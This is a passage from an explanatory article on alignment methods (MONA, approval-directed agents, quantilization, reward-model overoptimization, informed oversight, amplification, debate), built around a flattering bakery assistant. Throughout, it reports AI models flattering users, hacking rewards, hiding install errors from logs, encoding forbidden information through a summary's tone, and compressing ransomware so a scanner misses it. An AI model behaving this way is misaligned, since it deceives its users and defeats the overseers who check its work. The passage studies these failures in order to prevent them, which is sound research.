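In these experiments, nobody looked at an action's results before approving it. Doing so can bring the cheating back, even though it would seem to make the approval more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task, where the model first summarized an application and then decided on it. They had a separate, frozen model finish the task from each summary, and they used the reward for its decision as the approval for the summary. The model in training soon learned to convey the forbidden information through the summary's tone, which swayed the frozen model's decision.

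MONA had removed the model's incentive to cooperate with itself at later steps. The simulated outcome created a new incentive to cooperate with the frozen model, because a summary that led the frozen model to a highly rewarded decision now got high approval, even if the overseer didn't understand or endorse the trick. The same risk applies to hindsight feedback, in which people rate an answer after seeing its consequences.

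Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and whether the action would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. A stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the prediction.
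4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator, and the result becomes the approval.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which makes MONA the same as ordinary training.

They expect the overseer's prediction of an action's usefulness to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often recognize a good plan they couldn't have made. A prediction market can go wrong even though nobody simulates anything. Suppose traders bet on how satisfied the bakery owner will be next month. They may correctly expect that talking her out of cost forecasts will raise her ratings, and bid up the price of that plan. The assistant would then get approval today for manipulating her, and nobody could tell from the market price why traders favored the plan.

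Filan and Lindner agreed that the danger comes from an overseer who foresees that a plan will score well but not that it will do so by bad means. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to reward the plan, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner thought the dangerous case was less common than the other two. Filan suggested that it could arise when an agent sets up a company or another program to pursue a target, because the overseer can see that the target is right without being able to predict how the company or program will reach it.

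Outside a simple game, developers would usually have to learn the approval from examples, and Heath tested this in the camera game. One simple classifier learned to predict whether an action belonged to intended behavior, another learned to predict whether it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did as intended in only 11.9 percent of games. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. An agent that can barely push a box has little chance to cheat, so the result doesn't establish that learned approval is safe. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the cheating back.

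### Why flattery survives both methods

Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't solve sycophancy, because a model can flatter someone in a single response. In the bakery example, the glowing review gets the highest rating whether it is rated in advance or on the day. Training that ignores next month's ratings also gives the model no credit for frankness that would have been rated well then.

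Lindner told Filan that RLHF as developers typically do it is "kind of MONA already", because it optimizes one response at a time. Much of chatbot flattery therefore developed under training that was already short-sighted.

Decoupled approval fails for a different reason. Suppose the assistant drafts two reviews, gives the owner one of them and asks her to rate the other. If the review she receives puts her in a good mood, she may add a point to anything she rates that day, and decoupling cancels that point. But she still gives a glowing draft a 7 and a frank draft a 4, and that 3-point difference comes from the text she is judging. In the equation above, c would have to depend on k, so it would no longer separate from ∇ log π(k | s). One could also say that the 7 is her honest opinion of the draft. In that case there is no corruption to cancel, and the method teaches the assistant to flatter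 her even though it is working as designed.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Their proof doesn't cover what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the recorded rating specifically for queries about themselves. They suggest that the method may still work if the agent seldom takes such actions. This fits the earlier example of Arthur and Hugh, where hypnosis scored badly as long as Arthur was unlikely to use it. Flattery, by contrast, affects the owner's rating even if the assistant has never flattered her before, because she reads the flattering draft in order to rate it.

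She could instead rate a description that mentioned the missing deposit, but someone would have to know about the deposit to write it.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that having only single-step problems left is still progress, because a single action gives a model fewer ways to mislead an evaluator and usually does less damage. They advise developers to make the steps small enough to evaluate accurately. This is reasonable advice for an agent that might do something drastic in a long step, but it helps less with flattery, because the owner wouldn't discover the missing deposit by rating the review one paragraph at a time.

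A series of glowing reviews can also lower the owner's standards, even when training doesn't reward the agent for lowering them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that each step toward a serious multi-step hack might also look best to people. An agent that took those steps would complete the hack without any incentive to do so.

### What short-sighted training costs

A MONA agent depends on the overseer's foresight, so it will usually earn less measured reward than an agent that learns from the final result. The size of the gap depends on the quality of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if rᴬ equals the reward that a perfect agent would go on to collect, MONA finds the best possible policy. If rᴬ is instead the reward that a human expert would go on to collect, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because at each step it picks the action the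 expert would rate highest, even if the expert would not have thought of it.

The method gives up brilliant moves that nobody would have approved. Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. Filan questioned the example because the commentators found the move unusual but seemed to see some sense in it once it was played. Lindner agreed that a team of experts with time to think might have approved it. He often recognizes excellent research proposals that he couldn't have written, and he expects a short-sighted agent with good evaluators to become much better at research than he is. Filan proposed measuring the loss by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgment and seeing how far it surpassed that player.

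Developers can also compromise between MONA and ordinary training by letting the agent optimize over a few steps. Longer horizons generally make agents more capable and give them more room to cheat, although Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample in which looking two steps ahead does worse than looking one ahead. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo.

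In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and should improve monitoring first. They recommended MONA when developers can't trust their evaluation of results or their ability to judge what the agent does along the way. It may also be necessary when even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. That advice is almost two years old, and it depended on how capable models were and how easily people could catch them cheating.

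Farquhar and colleagues also warned against training an ordinary agent on a monitor's output. Suppose an agent assigned to earn money discovers that it can send out ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If training penalizes the agent whenever the scanner detects something, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent has no reason to learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't look useful to the overseer, even if the overseer had never thought about scanners. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

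There is still little evidence about more realistic tasks. The team also built an auction game to test whether ordinary training would teach two agents to collude, but the agents never settled into collusion under ordinary training or MONA, so the game couldn't show a benefit from MONA. In the comments on their blog post, the team wrote that its core members had moved on to other work and that they hoped others would continue. Lindner most wanted to see MONA tested on agents that people would want to build.

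### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo had already questioned the value of such methods in *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020). He pointed out that a model can plan ahead even if its training rewards one step at a time. Language models, for example, learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Ngo also argued that an overseer who wants a capable agent will have to approve of actions that lead to valuable situations. Gaining power often leads to such situations, so the agent may learn to seek power.

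In one of Ngo's examples, which Filan put to Lindner, an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will continue. The finished book would be pro-AI propaganda, but she imagines liking it, either because it would fool her or because she expects it to sell, so she approves the paragraph. Her forecast adds the future reward to the present rating, much as a simulator would.

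Lindner accepted that a model which did this could get the highest possible score under MONA. He thought training was much less likely to produce one, because Ngo's scenario seems to start with a model that already plans to mislead the overseer. Filan replied that small steps might be enough. An AI that makes chemicals might happen to produce one that makes its overseer slightly woozy and cheerful. If she predicts that she will be pleased later and approves the chemical for that reason, training will favor a slightly stronger one next time. Lindner's only objection was that this seemed improbable. The process would fail if the overseer asked herself why she was going to be pleased.

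Farquhar and colleagues also warn in their blog post that a model might acquire goals that differ from its reward, think about its own situation, and take a single action that commits its later selves to those goals. MONA gives it no incentive to do this, but training might still select a model that is good at its work and also inclined to think this way. In the camera game, MONA corrected an agent that had started out cheating every time. But that agent couldn't reason about its own training, so this is weak evidence about a model that could behave well in training to protect its plans.

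## Limiting how hard the agent searches for high ratings

An agent that takes the top-rated action will tend to take one whose rating is too high, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. This happens even if the overseer is honest, rates every action beforehand and can't be influenced by anything the agent does. Suppose the bakery assistant drafts many plans for the second shop and picks the one the owner would rate highest. Each rating combines the plan's real worth, meaning the rating she would give if she understood everything about it, with an error that may come from her judgment or from the assistant's model of her. Being good and being overrated both help a plan win, so the winner is usually somewhat overrated as well as good.

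### How the error grows

In the table, the real worth of the plans averages 4 out of 10, and the errors average 0. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The last column also assumes that one plan in 1,000 is worthless but the owner mistakenly gives it a 10.

| Plans compared | Her rating of the winner | Its real worth | Real worth if 1 plan in 1,000 fools her |
|---|---|---|---|
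| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 6.3 | 2.3 |

Without the flaw, the error in the winner's rating grows from 1.1 points with ten plans to 2.3 with a thousand. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. For errors that average zero, it is

expected worth = average + (rating − average) · Var(worth) / (Var(worth) + Var(error))

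The two variances are equal here, so half of the winner's ratings lead over the average plan is real. If the errors had twice the standard deviation, only a fifth of the lead would be real. In either case, the owner gains from a longer search, but by less than the ratings rise.

With the flaw, a longer search eventually hurts her. A batch of ten plans has a 1 percent chance of containing one that fools her, and a batch of a thousand has a 63 percent chance. Such a plan nearly always gets the highest rating in its batch. With a thousand plans, she would rate the top plan about 9.5 on average, so she would think the search was going very well.

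### Turner's objection

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that this problem rules out every design in which an AI's only motive is to find plans that some evaluator scores highly. He compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard. They behave alike at first, but the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates any plan that involves being near the gym. The second child notices this and spends more time there. Once he is far more intelligent, he might discover that a strange scribble on a blackboard would make his model of her return a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first child can also make mistakes, but he has no reason to look for them.

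Neither child tampers with anything. The evaluator doesn't have to exist, since Turner would say the same about an AI that maximized the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. Having the present overseer judge each plan, as Demski suggested, doesn't help, because the second child already goes by his mother's present judgment.

Turner therefore applied the objection to approval-directed agents, since even a Hugh who has thought for hours can be wrong. Turner expected little trouble if Arthur had only a few simple actions available, but he thought that if an action could be three paragraphs of English, a smart agent would find paragraphs that fool Hugh. He was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train an evaluator that was secure against an agent as intelligent as itself, and about 90 percent confident even if the evaluator was somewhat smarter.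 He argued that when the inventor of a plan knows how the judge decides and writes the plan to get a high score, judging it is not easier than inventing it, contrary to what people often hope.

Turner had earlier been more favorable to approval direction. In an online discussion of Christiano's work, he wrote that such an agent does what a predictor recommends at each step rather than maximizing a signal. He expected errors in the predictor to make the agent less useful without turning it against people. His earlier and later views can both be right. An agent that doesn't add up rewards over time has no reason to gather power for the sake of later ratings, but it may still compare a huge number of actions at a single step. The danger depends on how the agent finds its action. A network that produces the kind of action people have approved of before makes few comparisons, while a program that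 searches through every paragraph it could write makes an enormous number.

Another researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that Turner's alternative has a similar weakness. A child raised to value hard work might end up valuing difficulty instead, and enroll in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. A very capable agent would pursue a slightly wrong value like this as effectively as the right one. Choosing between the designs therefore means comparing the risk that the evaluator will be fooled with the risk that the agent's values will come out wrong. Shah also doubted that considering only two or three plans makes an agent safe, because whatever generates those plans may have learned to generate bad ones.

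Turner answered that the plans an agent comes up with depend on its training. An agent rewarded in training for high scores would learn to come up with plans such as studying how the evaluator works, while an agent that had learned to want what the scores were meant to measure wouldn't. Shah accepted much of this but thought it left the main question open, since Turner hadn't explained how to train an agent with the right values.

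### Approval for the agent's own thoughts

Christiano had anticipated part of this objection in 2014, when he proposed letting approval guide the agent's internal reasoning as well as its final choice.

While Arthur thinks, he makes many small decisions, such as which calculation to run, which plan to examine next and when to stop. In Christiano's design, he takes each of these steps because Hugh would approve of it, whereas an ordinary design would have him choose whatever steps best uncover the top-rated action. Suppose the bakery assistant could spend the next second looking for phrases that distract the owner from her costs. This would help it find a review she rates highly, but she would disapprove of the search itself, so the assistant doesn't start it, even though her ratings still contain mistakes that such a search could find.

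One commenter on Turner's argument suggested a similar safeguard. An agent could ask its evaluator to rate the plan "search very widely and do whatever scores highest". An evaluator that knew its own judgment was fallible would give this plan a low score, so the agent would use a more modest method.

Choosing small steps also weakens the optimizer's curse. With the same spread of worth and error as in the table, the highest-rated of three options is overrated by 0.6 points on average, compared with 2.3 for the highest-rated of a thousand. These errors could still add up over a long chain of thought.

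The design is demanding because somebody has to supply judgments about thoughts. Christiano admitted that there is far more data showing that X leads to Y than data showing that a user approves of X, but he considered this an ordinary machine learning problem. He had written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He said he could instead have labeled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice.

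The agent also can't check every step for Hugh's approval, because each check takes further steps. A computer's lowest-level steps, such as moving a number from one place to another, just follow its program. Christiano replied that a goal-directed machine has the same limit, and that in both cases programmers can choose the low-level rules, or have the machine learn them, to serve the larger aim. But if developers train the whole system on its final score, training will favor any internal step that raises the score, whether or not Hugh would have approved of it.

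Nobody appears to have built an agent whose thinking works this way throughout. In MONA, which uses a short training horizon, an overseer judges the steps an agent takes but not the computation that produces each step. Even an agent that worked this way throughout might still flatter the owner. She would reject the thought "distract her from the costs", but she might approve of "start with what she got right and keep her spirits up", which can also lead to a review that never mentions the rent deposit.

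### Choosing at random from the better actions

Another way to limit the search is to have the agent choose among high-scoring actions instead of always taking the top-rated one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea as quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, each weighted by how likely the person is to take it. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1 and a person's actions as the base, it acts as the person would in the highest-scoring 10% of cases.

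If D(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer takes a with probability D(a)/q if a is in the top fraction and 0 if it isn't, with an adjustment for an action on the boundary. Ryan Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states the resulting limit as

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Suppose one ordinary review in 1,000 contains some freak argument that earns a 10 from the owner and would ruin her. A maximizer that can find this review will always choose it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at most 0.001/0.1 = 1 percent of the time, however high its rating. The same reasoning limits the expected harm. If c(a) is a harm, zero or greater, that the score leaves out, then

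Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)c(a)

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times as much expected harm as ordinary behavior. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit can achieve a higher expected score.

The exponential reweighting that RLHF aims for has no such built-in limit. If the ruinous review has a reward 10 points above all the others, then at β = 1 its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises from 0.1 percent to about 96 percent.

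The limit doesn't prevent flattery because flattery is common to begin with. The table shows how often a quantilizer would choose a rare exploit in one case and a common kind of flattery in another, if each scores higher than every other option in its case.

| q | Exploit with base probability 0.1% | Flattery with base probability 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.1% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 80% |
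| 0.1 | 1% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 100% |

The formula still holds for flattery, but it gives an upper limit of 0.4/0.1 = 4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For the formula to guarantee at most 1 percent flattery at q = 0.1, flattery could make up no more than one in 1,000 ordinary answers. The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains the underlying assumption that a teacher may forget to penalize some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. Ratings that reward flattery break this assumption because they fail to penalize one of those common mistakes. Developers could use answers from unusually frank reviewers as the base distribution, but then most of the protection would come from the choice of reviewers rather than from limiting the search.

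Quantilization has other limits. It gives the best guarantee when actions can be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better. Carey showed that if the hidden part of the value has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee. MIRI reported that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an assistant has a 1 percent chance of choosing an exploit in each of 100 separate decisions, it has a 63 percent chance of choosing at least one. A harmful plan can also consist of ordinary steps. If each of three steps can become ten times as likely, the whole plan can become 1,000 times as likely.

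Carey tested quantilizers in three games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated hopper earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel without falling. Agents trained to maximize the misleading scores exploited them in all three games, and quantilizers achieved the real aims better. But imitating human players worked somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the games. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the hopper game, using the top 1 percent of the demonstrations.

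A developer can approximate a quantilizer for single answers by sampling 100 answers from a language model and choosing at random from the ten with the highest scores. This is harder to do for agents that act over long periods. In a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, a writer who favors a related idea said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Reward models under pressure

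Researchers can measure the optimizer's curse directly when they have a trusted score to compare with the one that training uses. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimized GPT-3-style language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. Gold scores rose at first and later fell while proxy scores kept climbing. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed

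R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β isn't the optimization pressure used above). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the score peaks at d = 2.5, and at d = 5 the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

The researchers attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its errors are no longer small and random. This corresponds to the last column of the first table. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance.

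*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that drop the reward model and train directly on preferred and rejected answers, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted it well. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: the true reward may keep improving, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. If it improves and then declines, a developer who can measure the true reward can look for the peak and stop there.

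Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how far it makes sense to optimize with a given amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization gains little and may do damage. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 8,192 answers per prompt, the best gold score closely followed the predicted curve as M rose from 600 to 300,000. Returns diminish quickly, since under this formula 500 times as many comparisons raise the gain by only about 40 percent.

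These experiments leave out one kind of error that matters for flattery. The gold model defines which answers are good, so if it rates flattery highly, a more flattering answer counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't measure the gap between what raters choose and what people really want. Better data can make a proxy match the bakery owner's ratings, including the 7 she gives the glowing review.

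### Penalties for leaving the base model

RLHF usually limits this search with a KL penalty, which has a mixed record. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. They warned that this might depend on their settings, but later work has also found the penalty disappointing.

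- *ARMOR* (2026) took a mathematics model at its best point, just before further training would have made it worse, and penalized departures from there. Weak penalties didn't prevent the decline, and a very strong one held back every change, good or bad.
- Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models on the scores of other language models. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, the trained models pleased them more and more while a stronger judge's scores fell, and a KL penalty brought no improvement. Judges that reasoned first led to high scores from the stronger judge too, but largely because the trained models had learned to fool it.
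- Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the penalty slows training and that some recent models do without it on tasks with rule-based rewards.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't fix the reward itself.

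More capable agents may find ways around the penalty. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the penalty can become unreliable when the base model predicts trusted behavior. In an unfamiliar situation, such a model gives few actions a very low probability, so an advanced agent may avoid a large penalty even when it does something no trusted person would do. Models in 2024 were too weak to fail in exactly this way, though a small experiment gave some support to the theory. A quantilizer with a learned base distribution might have the same weakness.

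Some newer methods target unreliable scores instead of limiting distance from the original model. Ackermann and colleagues argue that models often exploit sharp peaks in the reward, where a slight change to an answer would lose most of its score. Their method steers training toward flatter regions and outperformed the KL penalty with reward models, rule-based rewards and language-model judges. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers that look unlike the model's typical ones, so that best-of-N selection is less likely to pick an answer with an unreliable high score.

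Both methods are better suited to preventing rare exploits than flattery. Ackermann and colleagues didn't show that their method avoids regions that are flat but wrong, and flattery may well be in one, since the owner would probably like a glowing review in almost any wording. Praise isn't atypical either. Even a KL penalty strong enough to stop all change would leave the model as flattering as it was before, and the agreement penalty is designed to achieve no more than that.

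## Giving the evaluator better information

Limiting the search doesn't change what the ratings reward. The other main way to address flattery is to improve the ratings by giving the evaluator more information before she rates. Praise for a bad plan earns a high rating only if she can't tell that the praise is unhelpful or doesn't mind that it is. Better information corrects her ratings if she can't tell, but it does little if she doesn't mind.

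Suppose the bakery owner's rating of a review is the sum of how useful she thinks it is and how much she enjoys reading it.

| Her situation | Frank review | Glowing review |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the missing deposit | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Knows about it | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Knows about it, but loves praise | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 + 8 = 8 |

Learning about the deposit reverses her preference, unless she enjoys praise so much that she still chooses the glowing review. In that case the developer needs different raters or a different question, such as which review she would pay for.

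Real ratings probably mix the two. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators a few minutes to check a faulty program, and the evaluators mostly couldn't tell that it was faulty. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the people who preferred an AI that took their side may also have liked being agreed with.

### Knowing what the agent knows

Christiano called the technical form of this problem informed oversight. An informed overseer can work out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is. Arbital's *Informed oversight* calls the difficulty "a serious obstacle" to approval-directed agents and illustrates it with a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an action y and receives the reward B(y), which is B's estimate of the action's true worth U(y). If A can't predict where B's estimates are wrong, the best A can do is choose the action it believes is truly best.

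B can be more intelligent than A and still fail this test, because A knows how it produced the action and B may not. In Christiano's example, A is supposed to write original fiction but copies from a book, and B can't search every book to find out. Suppose A's own stories are worth 6. A more polished story is worth 8 if it is original and 0 if A copied it. B thinks that 5 percent of polished stories are copies, so it rates each one 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. This may be a fair average, but A knows which stories it copied, and a copy gets a higher rating than its own work. If B instead assumes that half are copies, the rating falls to 4. A then has no reason to copy, or to write a polished story of its own.

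B could instead look at A's thought processes. The LessWrong version of the article, *informed oversight*, points out that B would then have to understand something about how A's mind works. A readable record of the bakery assistant's reasoning would expose the omission if the assistant noticed the missing deposit and decided not to mention it. But if it never noticed, the record wouldn't show that the deposit was missing, and the owner would need someone who knew more than the assistant.

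*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a later form of the problem. A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner looks for actions that lead to good pictures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may have information about the tampering, but the person choosing between plans sees only a good picture.

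Christiano also argued briefly that solving informed oversight would help. Suppose the reward for each action is the value the overseer expects it to have. If the agent picks action 1 over action 2, the overseer must expect action 1 to be better. If the overseer also knows everything the agent knows, people have no reason to trust the agent's opinion over the overseer's, so they should expect action 1 to be better too. The argument assumes that the agent keeps choosing the action that would earn the most reward, which might not hold in situations unlike its training.

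### An overseer slightly ahead of the agent

Christiano's bootstrapping plan relies on an overseer only slightly more capable than the agent, who can notice and correct the agent's mistakes. One reader who summarized the plan this way added that it assumes a solution to informed oversight, because being slightly smarter doesn't help the overseer if the agent is hiding something.

Amplification is meant to provide this overseer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human who answers a question with access to a model M. The bakery owner could have one copy of her assistant check her sums, ask another what landlords usually demand, and have a third compare her forecast with other bakeries' first years. Together, she and the three copies should be better at judging a review than a single copy is at writing one.

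In approval-based amplification, developers train a model, M, to maximize the approval of Amp(M), a human who can consult M. The human and the model are meant to improve together, like Hugh and Arthur. Each answer gets its own score, so the method is compatible with myopic training. Hubinger compares it with a version in which M learns to imitate the assisted human's answers. With perfect training, imitation would lead to an enormous tree of humans consulting one another, while approval would lead to a tree in which humans alternate with models, and each model maximizes the approval of a human who consults an earlier model.

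Approval may produce better ideas than imitation, since the human only has to recognize them. But Hubinger raises several objections:

- Models could game the approval signal at every level of the tree. To guarantee safety, developers would have to predict the behavior of all these models as well as the humans.
- Training directly rewards M for fooling the human. M might therefore hide facts, or make its internal workings harder to read if the human inspects them.
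- M might produce convincing ideas that turn out to be bad. If their flaws take years to appear, the method will look better than it is.

The bakery owner would hear about the missing deposit within weeks but might not discover a bad clause in the lease until she tried to leave. Hubinger also thought a model trained for approval might make the human better at oversight if it had learned to give helpful information.

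Developers could avoid some of the gaming by asking the human for an answer first and scoring M by how closely its answer matches. Hubinger notes that this would bring back the tree of humans. M couldn't raise its score by flattering the human, because the human would already have answered. But M would also get no credit for a better answer than the human's.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

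Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches when people rate work they can only partly see. Let G be the true value of what a model did, and G_obs the value that a person would expect from what they saw. Ordinary RLHF trains the model to maximize G_obs. The person's mistakes come in two kinds:

- overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

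The definitions of deceptive inflation and overjustification both compare a trained model with one that behaves in the way that is actually best. In deceptive inflation, the trained model looks better, and the evaluator overestimates its performance more on average. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the trained model less, but the model performs worse because it puts too much effort into making its work visible. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. Summarizing last week's work needs only 15 minutes, but the student spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

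They prove that if RLHF favors a model that isn't truly the best over the one that is, the favored model must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. A model's average apparent value equals its average true value plus E⁺ minus E⁻, so a model that looks better than the best one but is really worse must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both.

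In their main example, an agent has to install CUDA, a package for running programs on Nvidia graphics cards. The user reads a log of the agent's work, and the agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped the installation or hidden a failed one.

In this example, the values are invented: a working installation is worth 10, skipping it 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −8. In the easy case, the installation works half the time, and the user thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a silent log means a hidden failure, so a silent log looks worth 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8. In the hard case, the installation works 10 percent of the time, and a suspicious user puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90 percent, so a silent log looks worth −7.2.

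| What the agent does | Easy: true value | Easy: apparent value | Hard: true value | Hard: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −7.2 |
| Installs it with errors visible | 2.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Installs it with errors hidden | 1 | 4.6 | −6.2 | −5.5 |

In the easy case, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In the hard case, the agent should skip the installation. But skipping looks like a cover-up, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, which is called overjustification. In small simulations of the CUDA task, Lang and colleagues found that agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion the researchers' theory predicted.

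The bakery owner faces a similar choice when a review mentions no mistakes. If she assumes the plan has none, she rewards the assistant for leaving out any it found, but if she always suspects it of holding something back, she may teach it to pad reviews of good plans with trivial objections.

Developers could allow for what the rater can't see by building the rater's beliefs into the training method. This found the truly best behavior in three of four test cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. It failed in a version of the CUDA task. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the ratings can't show how much the user minds the hiding. The method also requires knowing what each rater believes, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from person to person. They suggest mixing a few labor-intensive inspections of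 everything the model did with many quick ratings, or letting people question the model about what they can't see. Questioning would work only if the model answered truthfully, and getting it to do so is the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed with their cameras.

### Critics and debates

A developer can also give the evaluator a second AI that looks for mistakes in the first one's work. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers they could check. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. The same model, in the role of critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also judged solutions after hearing only from the proposer.

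The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairs. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions (a drop of 7.3 to 10 percentage points), while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. This kind of improvement is more useful against flattery, because each wrong answer a judge endorses trains the model to win approval without being right. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

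In the other two pairs, the critic had no effect. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and that the result may not apply to work without a checkable answer. The bakery owner's sales forecast has no such answer, although a critic could easily check whether her budget includes a deposit.

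Human judges may benefit more from hearing two sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements for three turns each, without knowing what the judge believed. In another condition, a single AI adviser argued for one statement and the judge could ask it questions. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement.

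| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Several people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The adviser argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, so it could lead people toward either. Carro and colleagues use this condition to represent ordinary RLHF, where a rater hears only from the model under review. Judges did better with debate, but their 58 percent accuracy is not far above the 50 percent they would get by guessing. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions that nobody had debated, but that improvement, from 51 to 58 percent, could easily be due to chance.

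The two AI judges in the table started with far more knowledge than the people, so debate had less to add. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant, but other AI judges didn't benefit consistently either. When similar judges discussed a question as a group, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed in more varied groups. Adding judges therefore doesn't guarantee a better verdict, and the mix of judges matters too.

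### Whether the critic would flatter her too

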